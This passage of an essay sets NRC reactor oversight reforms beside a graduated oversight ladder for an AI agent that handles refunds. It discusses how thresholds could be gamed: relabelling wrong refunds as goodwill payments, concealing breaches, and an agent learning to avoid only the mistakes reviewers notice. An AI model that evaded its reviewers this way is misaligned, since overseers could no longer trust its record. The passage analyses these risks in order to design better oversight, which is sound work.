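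Nilsen's CNN report on the proposal, *Trump has undermined the agency*, quotes Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, who pointed to the "self-inspections" that missed safety problems before the Fukushima disaster in Japan. An NRC official replied that the reduced inspections yielded few findings because plants had good practices. The staff also had evidence that doesn't depend on inspectors' judgements. Since 2020, reactors have averaged about half as many emergency shutdowns a year as in the system's first five years, and events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. These trends support some reduction, but they cannot show how many problems the inspections prevented.

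Grading by colour had faults, but it was probably an improvement on the broad grades it replaced. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, rates it higher than those grades in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*.

### Would developers game the scale?

A developer that knows the steps could aim to stay just below the next one. It might treat a deadline as permission to break a rule for seven days, or relabel wrong refunds as "goodwill payments" so they drop out of the check. This is a serious objection to the ladder, and publishing the thresholds makes such tricks easier.

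Reviewers can provide some protection by picking refunds at random and deciding for themselves which were wrong, because the operations team's main way to stay below the threshold is then to make fewer mistakes. The sample should include goodwill payments. Reviewers should also keep the results out of the agent's training data, because the agent might learn to avoid only the mistakes they notice.

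Hiding a breach is harder to prevent. Suppose a self-reported breach sends the agent back to stage two, which costs $20,000, while a hidden breach that reviewers discover leads to suspension, which costs $200,000. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, hiding a breach costs $10,000 on average, so a manager who cares only about money will hide it. If a self-reported breach led only to a $2,000 repair, reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above 1 percent.

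The NRC made a similar change early in 2026. According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, problems rated White no longer count towards a higher level of oversight if the plant finds them itself, although inspectors still follow them up. The agency hopes that more plants will look for problems and report them. A company could abuse such a rule by reporting the same fault every month and never fixing it. The retailer therefore gives the milder response only the first time a fault appears, and only if the agent hasn't already caused serious harm.

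Morgan Lewis also reports that several White findings no longer add up to the next level. That could benefit a plant whose poor management shows up as many small violations. In the refund example, a second independent warning raised the chance of danger from 7.5 to 39 percent, and a rule that judged each warning separately would ignore that increase. But breaches with a common cause, such as three findings from one broken pump, should count as a single warning.

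Withdrawing the agent for every breach would leave fewer thresholds to exploit. But any breach would then cost $200,000 whether or not the operations team reported it, so reporting one would never save the team money.
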